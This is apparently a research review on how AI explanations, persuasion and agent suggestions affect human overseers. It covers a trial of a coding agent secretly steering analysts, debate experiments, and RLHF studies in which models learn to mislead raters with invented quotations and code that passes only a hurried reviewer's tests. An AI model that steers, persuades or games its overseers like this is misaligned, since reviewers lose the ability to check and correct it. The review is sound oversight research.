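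The same audit found that the tool's reasons were less reliable than its verdicts. When people and the tool both failed an application, people judged at least one of the tool's selected reasons incorrect 53% of the time. Its longer written rationales did better, and people judged 63% of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. An overseer who overruled this tool because of a false reason would often have overturned a verdict that people shared.

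Another problem with the experiment is that its 3,002 decisions covered few distinct AI recommendations. Wright describes the two AI conditions as using the same recommendations, so GPT-4 could have got at most 48 wrong. If it wrongly recommended rejecting eight applications, all the evidence on false negatives would come from those eight, however many people read each one. A single unusually persuasive rationale could then account for much of the effect. Reducing this risk would require more applications rather than more screeners.

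GPT-4 is also an old model. A more accurate one would issue fewer wrong rejections, so a foundation would lose fewer good applications even if screeners followed each wrong rejection just as readily. But its explanations for the remaining mistakes might be more persuasive. Nobody has repeated the MIT Solve experiment with a current model to find out which change matters more.

### Analysts whose agent had taken a side

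An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. Its overseer sees a long series of suggestions, most of which never appear as recommendations to accept or reject. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, published in October 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports a randomised trial of how such suggestions affect professionals. According to the paper, people usually assume that the agent does the work and the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

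For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each practitioner worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to assess whether an advisory service for farmers had raised productivity at a fictional cooperative and to recommend extending the service to every farm or closing it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions the practitioners faced, each with two defensible options.

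| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue the service | Roll it out |

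For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option.

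On the first four decisions, analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Its direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points (p = .069), and with only 50 people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 35 points. But the earlier choices also strongly influenced the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four coin flips correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

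None of this is overreliance, because no option was wrong. An analyst with no view on whether to weight farms equally loses nothing by taking a competent colleague's suggestion, and many of these analysts probably had no view. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

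Indifference is a weaker explanation for following the agent when an analyst had already chosen a side. Those analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. These figures must come from a small number of cases. Fifty analysts made about 200 analytical decisions, and if the agent gave its view first in 77% of them, the analyst could have done so in at most about 46. The agent would have disagreed in roughly half of those.

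The trial also measured how often analysts made recommendations that contradicted their own results, which resembles a mistake. The cooperative's board had set a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% as the threshold for continuing the service, so recommending a rollout after estimating a smaller gain was a contradiction. The agent's leaning made this kind of mismatch 23 points more common, but the estimate is very uncertain (p = .110). A larger trial could properly test whether an agent can persuade experts to go against their own findings.

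### Borrowed reasons

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not forgotten what happened.

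Some of this overlap would occur without copying. The reasons for comparing changes over time are standard in textbooks on causal inference, so an analyst who chose that method without the agent's help would probably give the same ones. Near-identical wording is harder to explain by shared training. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent and repeated its reasons when asked.

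Either way, the analysts' reports can mislead whoever reads them next. If the programme officer writes in the file that the team lost its statistician and will stall again, an appeals panel may count that as a human judgment confirming the AI's, even though the officer is restating the AI's rationale. A second human reviewer would then be less of a check than it seems.

Agreement between colleagues would also become weaker evidence. KIberblick reports that the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers assigned it no preferences. If two analysts work separately with such an agent and each follows its preference 86% of the time, they will agree on a given decision about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), compared with 50% if each chose at random. Their manager could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

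There were good reasons for the analysts to use the agent. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the median analysis took 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it, and the share with serious flaws in method or code was 6% with the agent and 55% without it. An organisation might reasonably accept some loss of independence in return for that. But a careful reviewer could find those flaws, whereas a reviewer looking for errors would pass a perfectly executed analysis that rested on the agent's preferences.

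For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), researchers watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts completed less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work. The study can't establish that delegation caused the errors, because it had only 20 participants and they chose how much to delegate, so weaker participants may have delegated more.

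The Anthropic trial did not test the effect of story form. The agent argued for its preferences in conversation, and no group received the preferences without arguments or the arguments in a different form. The agent was also writing the code, so going along with it was usually the easiest way to finish. KIberblick compares the agent's influence to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal sways the rest of a discussion even when no reasons or story accompany it.

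KIberblick lists other limits of the trial. The researchers instructed the agent to take sides and used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their plan after the first 17 participants had begun, but the late registration is unlikely to matter much for the main effect because that effect is so large.

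### When the overseer argues back

The study "Persuasion Bombing" looked at professionals who asked a model to defend a rationale they doubted. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that when professionals try to validate a model's output, the model can push back and try to persuade them to accept its answer. According to the subtitle of "Persuasion Bombing", validating AI gets harder the more people question it.

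These professionals had objections and voiced them, although psychologists worry that a story prevents objections from forming. Unlike a printed brochure, a chatbot can respond to each new doubt with a new argument. An AI can therefore win people over by answering their objections as well as by lowering their urge to argue back.

A good adviser should defend a right answer against a mistaken objection, so pushing back is not a fault in itself. It becomes harmful if the model defends wrong answers just as firmly. In that case, the model's persistence is no more evidence that it is right than the coherence of its stories, but the overseer may still come away more convinced.

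The programme officer would do better to ask the research team why its last project was late, because the answer would come from someone who was there and the model could not influence it.

### Professionals who looked away or said no

Explanations at work do not always increase acceptance of AI advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI system's advice on nurses' shifts. With explanations, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. The researchers concluded that explanations had partly replaced independent checking, which is what the MIT Solve team believes happened to its screeners. Yet the explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice people accepted or how confident they were.

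So readers can stop checking the evidence without becoming detectably more compliant. Looking at the shift plan may never have led people to reject much advice, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest change. In either case, an employer who monitored only acceptance rates would have missed that staff were looking at the evidence less.

In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied a large multinational fashion company. Staff sometimes rejected recommendations from an algorithm they could interpret because they overestimated how well they understood the underlying process. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting. Staff were sometimes more willing to accept advice from an algorithm they could not interpret, in part because respected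 colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

Wright reports that the MIT Solve team blames an illusion of understanding for excessive trust in rationales. At the fashion company, where people used an interpretable algorithm rather than a written rationale meant to persuade them, a similar illusion made them too ready to overrule it. People who wrongly think they understand a recommendation could err in either direction, depending on whether it agrees with their own theory of the case.

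Some people choose not to read AI explanations. In experiments by the economist Alex Chan, described by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were especially likely to avoid explanations that might involve race or gender, and this difference nearly vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. The MIT Solve experiment gave rationales to everyone in one condition, so it could not measure whether people would avoid them. If staff have to click to open a rationale, they may accept many wrong recommendations based on the verdict alone.

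## Experiments on what makes AI text persuasive and what training rewards

Developers shape the explanations that overseers read, partly by training models on people's ratings of their answers. If people find stories more convincing than other text, this training could make story-shaped explanations more common, including ones that justify wrong answers. Whether it does depends on which styles of AI text persuade people and what models learn to write when they are trained to win approval.

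### Storytelling against information in political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasion styles in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models and rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers told each model which side to argue for. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

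For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight prompts. One told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and it moved people 8.34 points towards the model's side relative to the control group. The other seven added a strategy. The table's figures come from the supplement to Hackenburg and colleagues' final paper. The last column counts checkable factual claims in the third experiment only.

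| Strategy | Persuasion compared with the plain prompt, in points | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Supply facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mix any of the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the person's views first | −1.53 | 2.4 |
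| Plain prompt | 0 | 4.3 |

Storytelling persuaded people, but no more than the plain prompt did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 points, so any average advantage must be small. Supplying facts worked clearly better, which matches human research showing that statistics tend to shift beliefs more than stories do.

However, the storytelling prompt asked for something quite different from the grant rationale. It told the model to open with a sympathetic, emotional anecdote about someone it had supposedly talked to online. Participants may have doubted that an AI had talked to such a person. The prompt for facts told the model to build "a logical case", which could easily include a chain of causes. The experiment therefore compares anecdotes with evidence, and both kinds of conversation may have contained story-shaped explanations in the strict sense.

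Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains much of the difference between strategies. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was strong (0.77), but the estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Showing that other people agree produced about as many claims as debating did but none of the persuasive benefit, so the kind of claim probably matters as well as the number.

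Claims were also less accurate under the facts prompt. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. That model also made about 28 claims per conversation under the facts prompt and about 9 under the others, so the number of false claims rose from roughly 2 to roughly 11. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a version of Llama 3.1 that it could make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

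Hackenburg and colleagues compared the strategies only in conversation, where the model could answer objections. A single 200-word message from GPT-4o, which is closer to a written rationale, moved people 6.1 points, about 3 points less than a conversation with the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, though Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample. Participants in both studies gave opinions on policy, so the results can't show which style makes people miss more errors.

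### AI writers compared with human writers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (g = 0.02, 95% CI −0.05 to 0.09). If stories were the main source of persuasive power, one might expect human writers to do better than AI, because they have experiences of their own to tell. Only one of the seven studies was about stories written by ChatGPT, and the meta-analysis lists it among those in which AI failed to outperform people.

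They also report that human messages tended to be more vivid and personal, while AI messages relied more on analysis and coherent information. One study they cite for this is *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with 4,829 people, AI messages shifted attitudes even on polarised policies such as a ban on assault weapons.

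AI can evidently persuade people without much emotion or storytelling. But the texts compared differed in author as well as style, so the comparison can't show whether logic persuades more than emotion. Hölbling and colleagues suggest that AI may do best where facts and logic matter most, and worse where an audience wants empathy or an authentic story, but they didn't test this directly. To explain the differences between studies, they fitted a model with six coefficients to only twelve results, and they warn that it may overfit.

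The parity between AI and humans in persuasion is already out of date. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now beats expert persuaders, in a comparison that included four world debating champions.

### Explanations attached to wrong labels

An experiment on news headlines is more relevant to oversight than one on political opinions, because an overseer has to decide what is true. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". Others saw the label followed by "because" and an explanation by GPT-3. Half of the explanations were deceptive, meaning they defended the wrong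 label.

Wrong labels on their own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, in each case less than half the effect of the label alone. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

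Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that false explanations may benefit from novelty or emotional content, as fake news does. The difference could also arise from the rating scale if most people's first ratings leaned towards the truth, because deceptive explanations would then have had more room to change them. For example, someone who first rates a false headline at 2 can move down only one point after an honest explanation but up three points after a deceptive one.

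The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right, so a valid explanation could still rely on an invented fact. The most useful result for oversight is that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (p = .02). That is about as much as a deceptive explanation added on average, so at least some readers seem to have noticed that the reasons didn't support the label. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

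This result needs a larger test. The researchers used only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation. If half the headlines were false, the comparison was between about seven valid explanations and seven invalid ones, written about different headlines. Some explanations may have been more believable for reasons unrelated to their logic.

By this standard, most story-shaped explanations are invalid. If the foundation's rules excluded any proposal that didn't name a statistician, then the lack of one would guarantee rejection. The grant story instead relies on the next project stalling the same way an earlier one did, which might not happen even if every sentence about the past is true. If readers penalised every such gap, stories would be a poor way to defend wrong answers. But people often have good reason to accept an argument that makes its conclusion likely without guaranteeing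 it, and a causal story can make a weak argument of that kind look strong.

### How ratings can reward a wrong answer

A model doesn't need instructions to deceive in order to produce a convincing defence of a wrong answer. Ordinary training could teach it to. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People rate a model's answers, or choose the better of two.
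2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.
3. The original model writes many more answers. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Nothing in this procedure measures whether an answer is right. It measures whether an answer resembles those that raters approved of.

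Suppose a developer trains the foundation's screening system in this way. One proposal deserves approval, because a late ethics approval caused the delay in the team's last project and the new project already has its approval. The explanation for the delay is on page 40 of the file. The system writes two answers:

> Approve. The proposal meets the criteria. The summary doesn't explain why the last project was late.

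> I recommend rejecting the new proposal. The team lost its only statistician, the work stalled and the project finished fourteen months late. The new proposal names no statistician, so it will stall the same way.

A rater with three minutes doesn't get to page 40. The rater prefers the rejection because it seems to account for everything, while the approval has an acknowledged gap. The reward model learns from that choice, and the system becomes a little more likely to produce similar stories about other proposals.

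The effect can be large even if raters are usually sensible. Imagine that the system is right 70% of the time whichever style it uses. Raters approve 85% of right answers in either style, but they approve 40% of wrong answers in the plain style and 65% of wrong answers told as stories. The average approval rates are:

plain style: 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 71.5%

story style: 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.65 = 79.0%

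Training would favour stories, although they are no more accurate. To get 79% approval in the plain style, the system would have to be right about 87% of the time. If learning to tell a good story is easier than becoming that much more accurate, the system will tend to learn storytelling first.

The example assumes that raters are more lenient towards stories. If they were more lenient towards statistics or confident language, the same arithmetic would favour those.

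### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that this can happen with a standard training procedure. The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In one, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a small model wrote a program to solve a problem.

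The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on ratings of arguments about the same kind of question and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. For the programming task, they imitated a hurried human reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

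| | Reading, ratings for this task | Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training, but overreliance (last row) rose by 18 to 24 points. In the first column, people ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

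The first two rows also show which outputs gained approval. Approving another wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving another right one raises approval and lowers the error rate. For the programs, approval and error rose by almost exactly the same amount, so if correctness stayed the same, essentially all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena ratings, people approved about 8 more wrong answers in every 100 outputs and only 1 more right one. With the task's own ratings, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones.

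The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answer was correct. Those models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the damage came from the ratings rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

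Some of what the reading model learned resembles the coherence problem. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot. It also selected misleading passages and invented evidence that people found believable.

But in one published example, training replaced something close to a story with a dense set of claims, much as one would expect from Hackenburg and colleagues' results. Asked about moving research funds to open-access journals, the untrained and trained versions of the model chose the same wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. The untrained model gave a causal account in which publishers stop charging readers, free up money and attract more authors. The trained model presented what looked like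 quotations from economic studies, full of figures in millions and billions. An evaluator who agreed with the trained model mentioned the statistics.

The programs show even more clearly that AI output can persuade without a story. Training made them harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's own tests.

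These effects may differ in size in other settings. The models were small even for 2024, and only ten people judged the programs. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. A programme officer with an afternoon and the whole file should catch more errors. But many people who rate outputs for training are also in a hurry, and Wen and colleagues note that some spend about a minute on a comparison.

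### Selecting replies for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues later ran a much larger related study with persuasion as the explicit goal. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. In new conversations, a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest.

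In the two versions of Llama 3.1 tested, this made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive, added about one factual claim per conversation, and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In leading commercial models, persuasion rose by an average of only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

The reward model gave higher scores to replies with more claims, but it never compared a story with a set of facts, because the researchers picked the strategy first and all the candidates followed it. An experiment that used the reward model to compare replies across strategies would show more directly whether selection for persuasion favours stories.

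Using persuasive text in training doesn't always reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained Llama to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, its share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, while its persuasiveness hardly changed. The effect on accuracy depends on how the training uses people's reactions. Imitation copies whole conversations, including any accurate facts, whereas selection favours any feature that raises the predicted score.

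Commercial models can also become more persuasive and less accurate between versions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell by 12.5 percentage points. OpenAI does not publish enough about its training to show whether human ratings caused these changes.

### Rewarding reasons that are true but incomplete

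Ratings also give a model little incentive to explain its answers faithfully, since raters can't see what caused an answer. That may be one reason models often failed to mention hints they had used, as Barez and colleagues report in their review of such tests. But the tests don't establish that ratings were the cause, since the models had gone through several kinds of training.

Checking that the stated reasons are true would not fully solve the problem. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations of decisions made by fixed rules, where a computer can work out exactly what caused each decision. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model explains that the family's assets are too high, which is true. But if the family brings its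 assets below the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

The same could happen to the grant applicants. Suppose the foundation also rejects any budget above a fixed cap, and this proposal exceeds it. The story about the statistician could be completely accurate, but a team that hired one and reapplied would be rejected again.

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it mentions could reverse the decision. When several reasons are each enough to force a refusal, the explanation has to mention at least one fact from each. The family's explanation mentions the assets but not the home, so it isn't recourse-valid.

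Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations for seven sets of rules. When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether the explanation cited a true one was no better than chance at identifying explanations that would help the applicant (it scored 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). AI judges asked whether the reasons were correct approved nearly every explanation. A strong judge did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

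That difference matters for training because a rater who rewards true reasons will give full marks to an explanation that leaves out half the causes, while a rater who asks what would happen next might notice the omission. The leading commercial models already gave explanations that could help in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. But most of the models that reasoned before answering, including commercial ones, fell below 80% when there were four or more independent reasons.

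Story form could make this kind of omission more likely. A story usually follows one chain of events, so an unrelated budget cap would interrupt the account of the missing statistician, while in a list it would just be another item. When Arunkumar asked for every rule behind a refusal, every open model with room to improve gave more useful explanations. But that request changed the content as well as the layout, so the result doesn't show that lists are more complete than stories containing the same number of reasons.

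### Dense facts and causal links

These experiments give little reason to expect training to favour stories over other forms of persuasion. Models told to use anecdotes were no more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, but models told to use dense factual claims were. Training on approval improved fake quotations and unreadable code as readily as causal arguments. A developer who removed stories from a model's rationales could therefore still have a model that misleads its overseers.

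The two styles can also appear together. The trained model in Wen and colleagues' study learned both to supply figures and to argue more consistently, and nobody has measured how much each contributed to its persuasiveness. Researchers could test this by writing four versions of the same rationale, with few or many facts and with or without causal links, and attaching each version to both right and wrong verdicts.

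Even if both styles mislead equally often, they call for different kinds of checking. Text dense with facts takes a long time to verify in full, but a spot check can be effective. In the conversations with GPT-4o, roughly 11 of 28 claims were false under the facts prompt and 2 of 9 under the other prompts. Someone who checked three claims at random would find at least one false claim about 79% of the time in the dense version and 58% of the time in the sparse one. Finding one wouldn't settle whether the AI's conclusion was wrong, but it would be a good reason to read more carefully.

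A spot check is much less useful against the grant story, because each separate fact in it is correct. The mistake is in the causal link, which no single page of the file has to contradict. To find it, the programme officer would have to think of another cause and look for evidence of it, and a good story might suppress that kind of objection.

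## Experiments with judges who hear one adviser or two opponents

A second adviser could help the programme officer look for another cause of the delay by arguing against the first. Researchers have tested this idea by comparing consultancy, in which a judge hears one adviser who may be defending a wrong answer, with debate, in which two advisers defend opposing answers.

### One question, heard two ways

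Many of these experiments use reading comprehension because researchers can hide the text from the judge, who then knows less than the advisers. The question below is made up, but the rules come from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023).

In a science fiction story of about 5,000 words, an engineer named Oram switches off a space station's beacon. The judge has to choose between two answers about why Oram did this, without seeing the story. The correct answer is that the station's hospital needed the power, and the other is that Oram was hiding the station from raiders.

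In a consultancy, chance decides which answer the adviser defends. Suppose it is the raiders.

1. The judge gives a starting probability for each answer, usually close to 50%.
2. The consultant, who has the whole story, writes up to 1,500 characters. Up to 500 of these can be quotations, which the software certifies as word for word. This consultant argues that Oram saw the raiders coming, and quotes the line "The black ship cleared the moon, and the beacon died."
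3. The judge asks whether Oram ever mentions hiding.
4. The consultant quotes Oram telling a colleague that nobody must find the station. Oram said this years earlier, about a tax inspector, but the judge has no way of knowing that.
5. The judge asks another question, or stops and gives a final probability.

Both quotations are genuine. The causal link between them is false, as it is in the grant story.

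In a debate, the two advisers write their opening statements at the same time, each with half the space. The one defending the hospital quotes the line "'The ward gets every watt,' said Oram, and threw the switch." The judge comments, and then each adviser replies to the other's statement, so the one defending the raiders has to explain that line away.

Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by a score that rewards honest doubt:

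score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who continues twice scores −0.25 if they end up 90% sure of the right answer and −3.42 if they end up 90% sure of the wrong one. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Each adviser's score depends on the probability the judge gives to that adviser's answer.

A judge in a consultancy is in much the same position as an overseer reading a single rationale. Every reason they are given supports one verdict, so they have to think of any objections themselves. In a debate, an opponent who knows the material and benefits from finding objections raises them. That could help a reader who has stopped coming up with as many counterarguments, or one who has many doubts but lacks the facts to support them. These experiments only partly resemble oversight, since the programme officer can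 open the file and the foundation's AI is presumably right more than half the time.

### From handwritten digits to student debaters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In their example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska, and the other suggests Bali, which sounds better. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller can decide without comparing every possible destination.

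The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues show how this could let a judge settle a question too large to check. Suppose one debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the opponent thinks the total is wrong. The first debater must also state the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. Repeating this about 20 times leaves a single number in dispute, which the judge can test. The method assumes that the opponent can tell which half contains the error.

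"AI safety via debate" reported one experiment, which used an image classifier as the judge instead of a person. The classifier could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two programs argued for different digits by revealing pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The programs couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed, and later experiments gave human judges a similar guarantee by certifying quotations.

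In the first trials with written arguments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer reading questions. Michael and colleagues got a better result the next year. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who could not read the story at all, and judges who could ask questions.

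The study's 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). The comparison was not fully randomised, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project and the participants changed over time. However, the study's robustness checks support the result.

Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If consultants were assigned right and wrong answers equally often, judges must have accepted about 88% of the right ones, slightly more than the 84% they got right in debates. In that case, an opponent helped only when a lone adviser would have defended the wrong answer.

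Michael and colleagues also read every session in which the judge chose wrongly. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants quoted more text per round than the two debaters combined (about 402 characters compared with 362), but the dishonest ones chose passages that fitted their answer, and no opponent was there to quote the others. A few judges extracted the evidence by careful questioning, but the researchers expect that to get harder as advisers become more skilled.

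The mistakes in debates had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round. In each format, the researchers attributed about a quarter of the mistakes to a dishonest adviser playing on the judge's false intuitions, which a plausible story could do very well. They blamed rhetoric and style for only 8% in each format, or about two cases each. This is some evidence that fine writing was not the main danger, although judges may not know when they have accepted an account because it was coherent.

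### Language models as debaters

When Michael and colleagues replaced the human advisers with GPT-4, debate had no advantage over a single adviser. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely answered its opponent's points. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer but only 74% when it defended a right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, and chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each statement. They capped transcripts at 900 words in both formats, so a difference in length can't explain their results. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones.

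| Study | Advisers | Judges | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, for example by choosing from more or fewer drafts. The model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were, because selection improved the consultants' defence of wrong answers more than their defence of right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for the truth, so they had more room to improve at arguing for falsehoods. The consultancy result resembles what Wen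 and colleagues found when they trained models on human approval.

The debate result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could create an "alternative narrative" in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge with no access to the text could not discover this. A second story helps the judge check the first only if the judge can tell which one fits the facts.

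Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the benefit of debate extends beyond questions about hidden passages. They used language models as judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but on text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, it was at most slightly better than having the judge answer alone. On hidden-passage questions, judges did best when they were given the passage. The programme officer may therefore judge better by reading the file than by hearing two advisers argue about it.

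### Judges who already believe something

Nobody has strong views about Oram, but an overseer may have an opinion about the case and will probably also believe that the AI is usually right. Either belief can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks.

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. They knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before chatting with it freely. Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. GPT-4 got only a quarter of the questions wrong, so a loss of three percentage points on the rest would cancel a gain of nine on those.

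In the same paper's second study, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them even when they were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a result from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), in which people chatting with an unreliable assistant outperformed both the assistant and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who continued past one turn were less likely to be right. Some participants may have succeeded just by answering what they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest. This strategy requires no skill at judging the AI's arguments, and it works only while people know things the AI doesn't.

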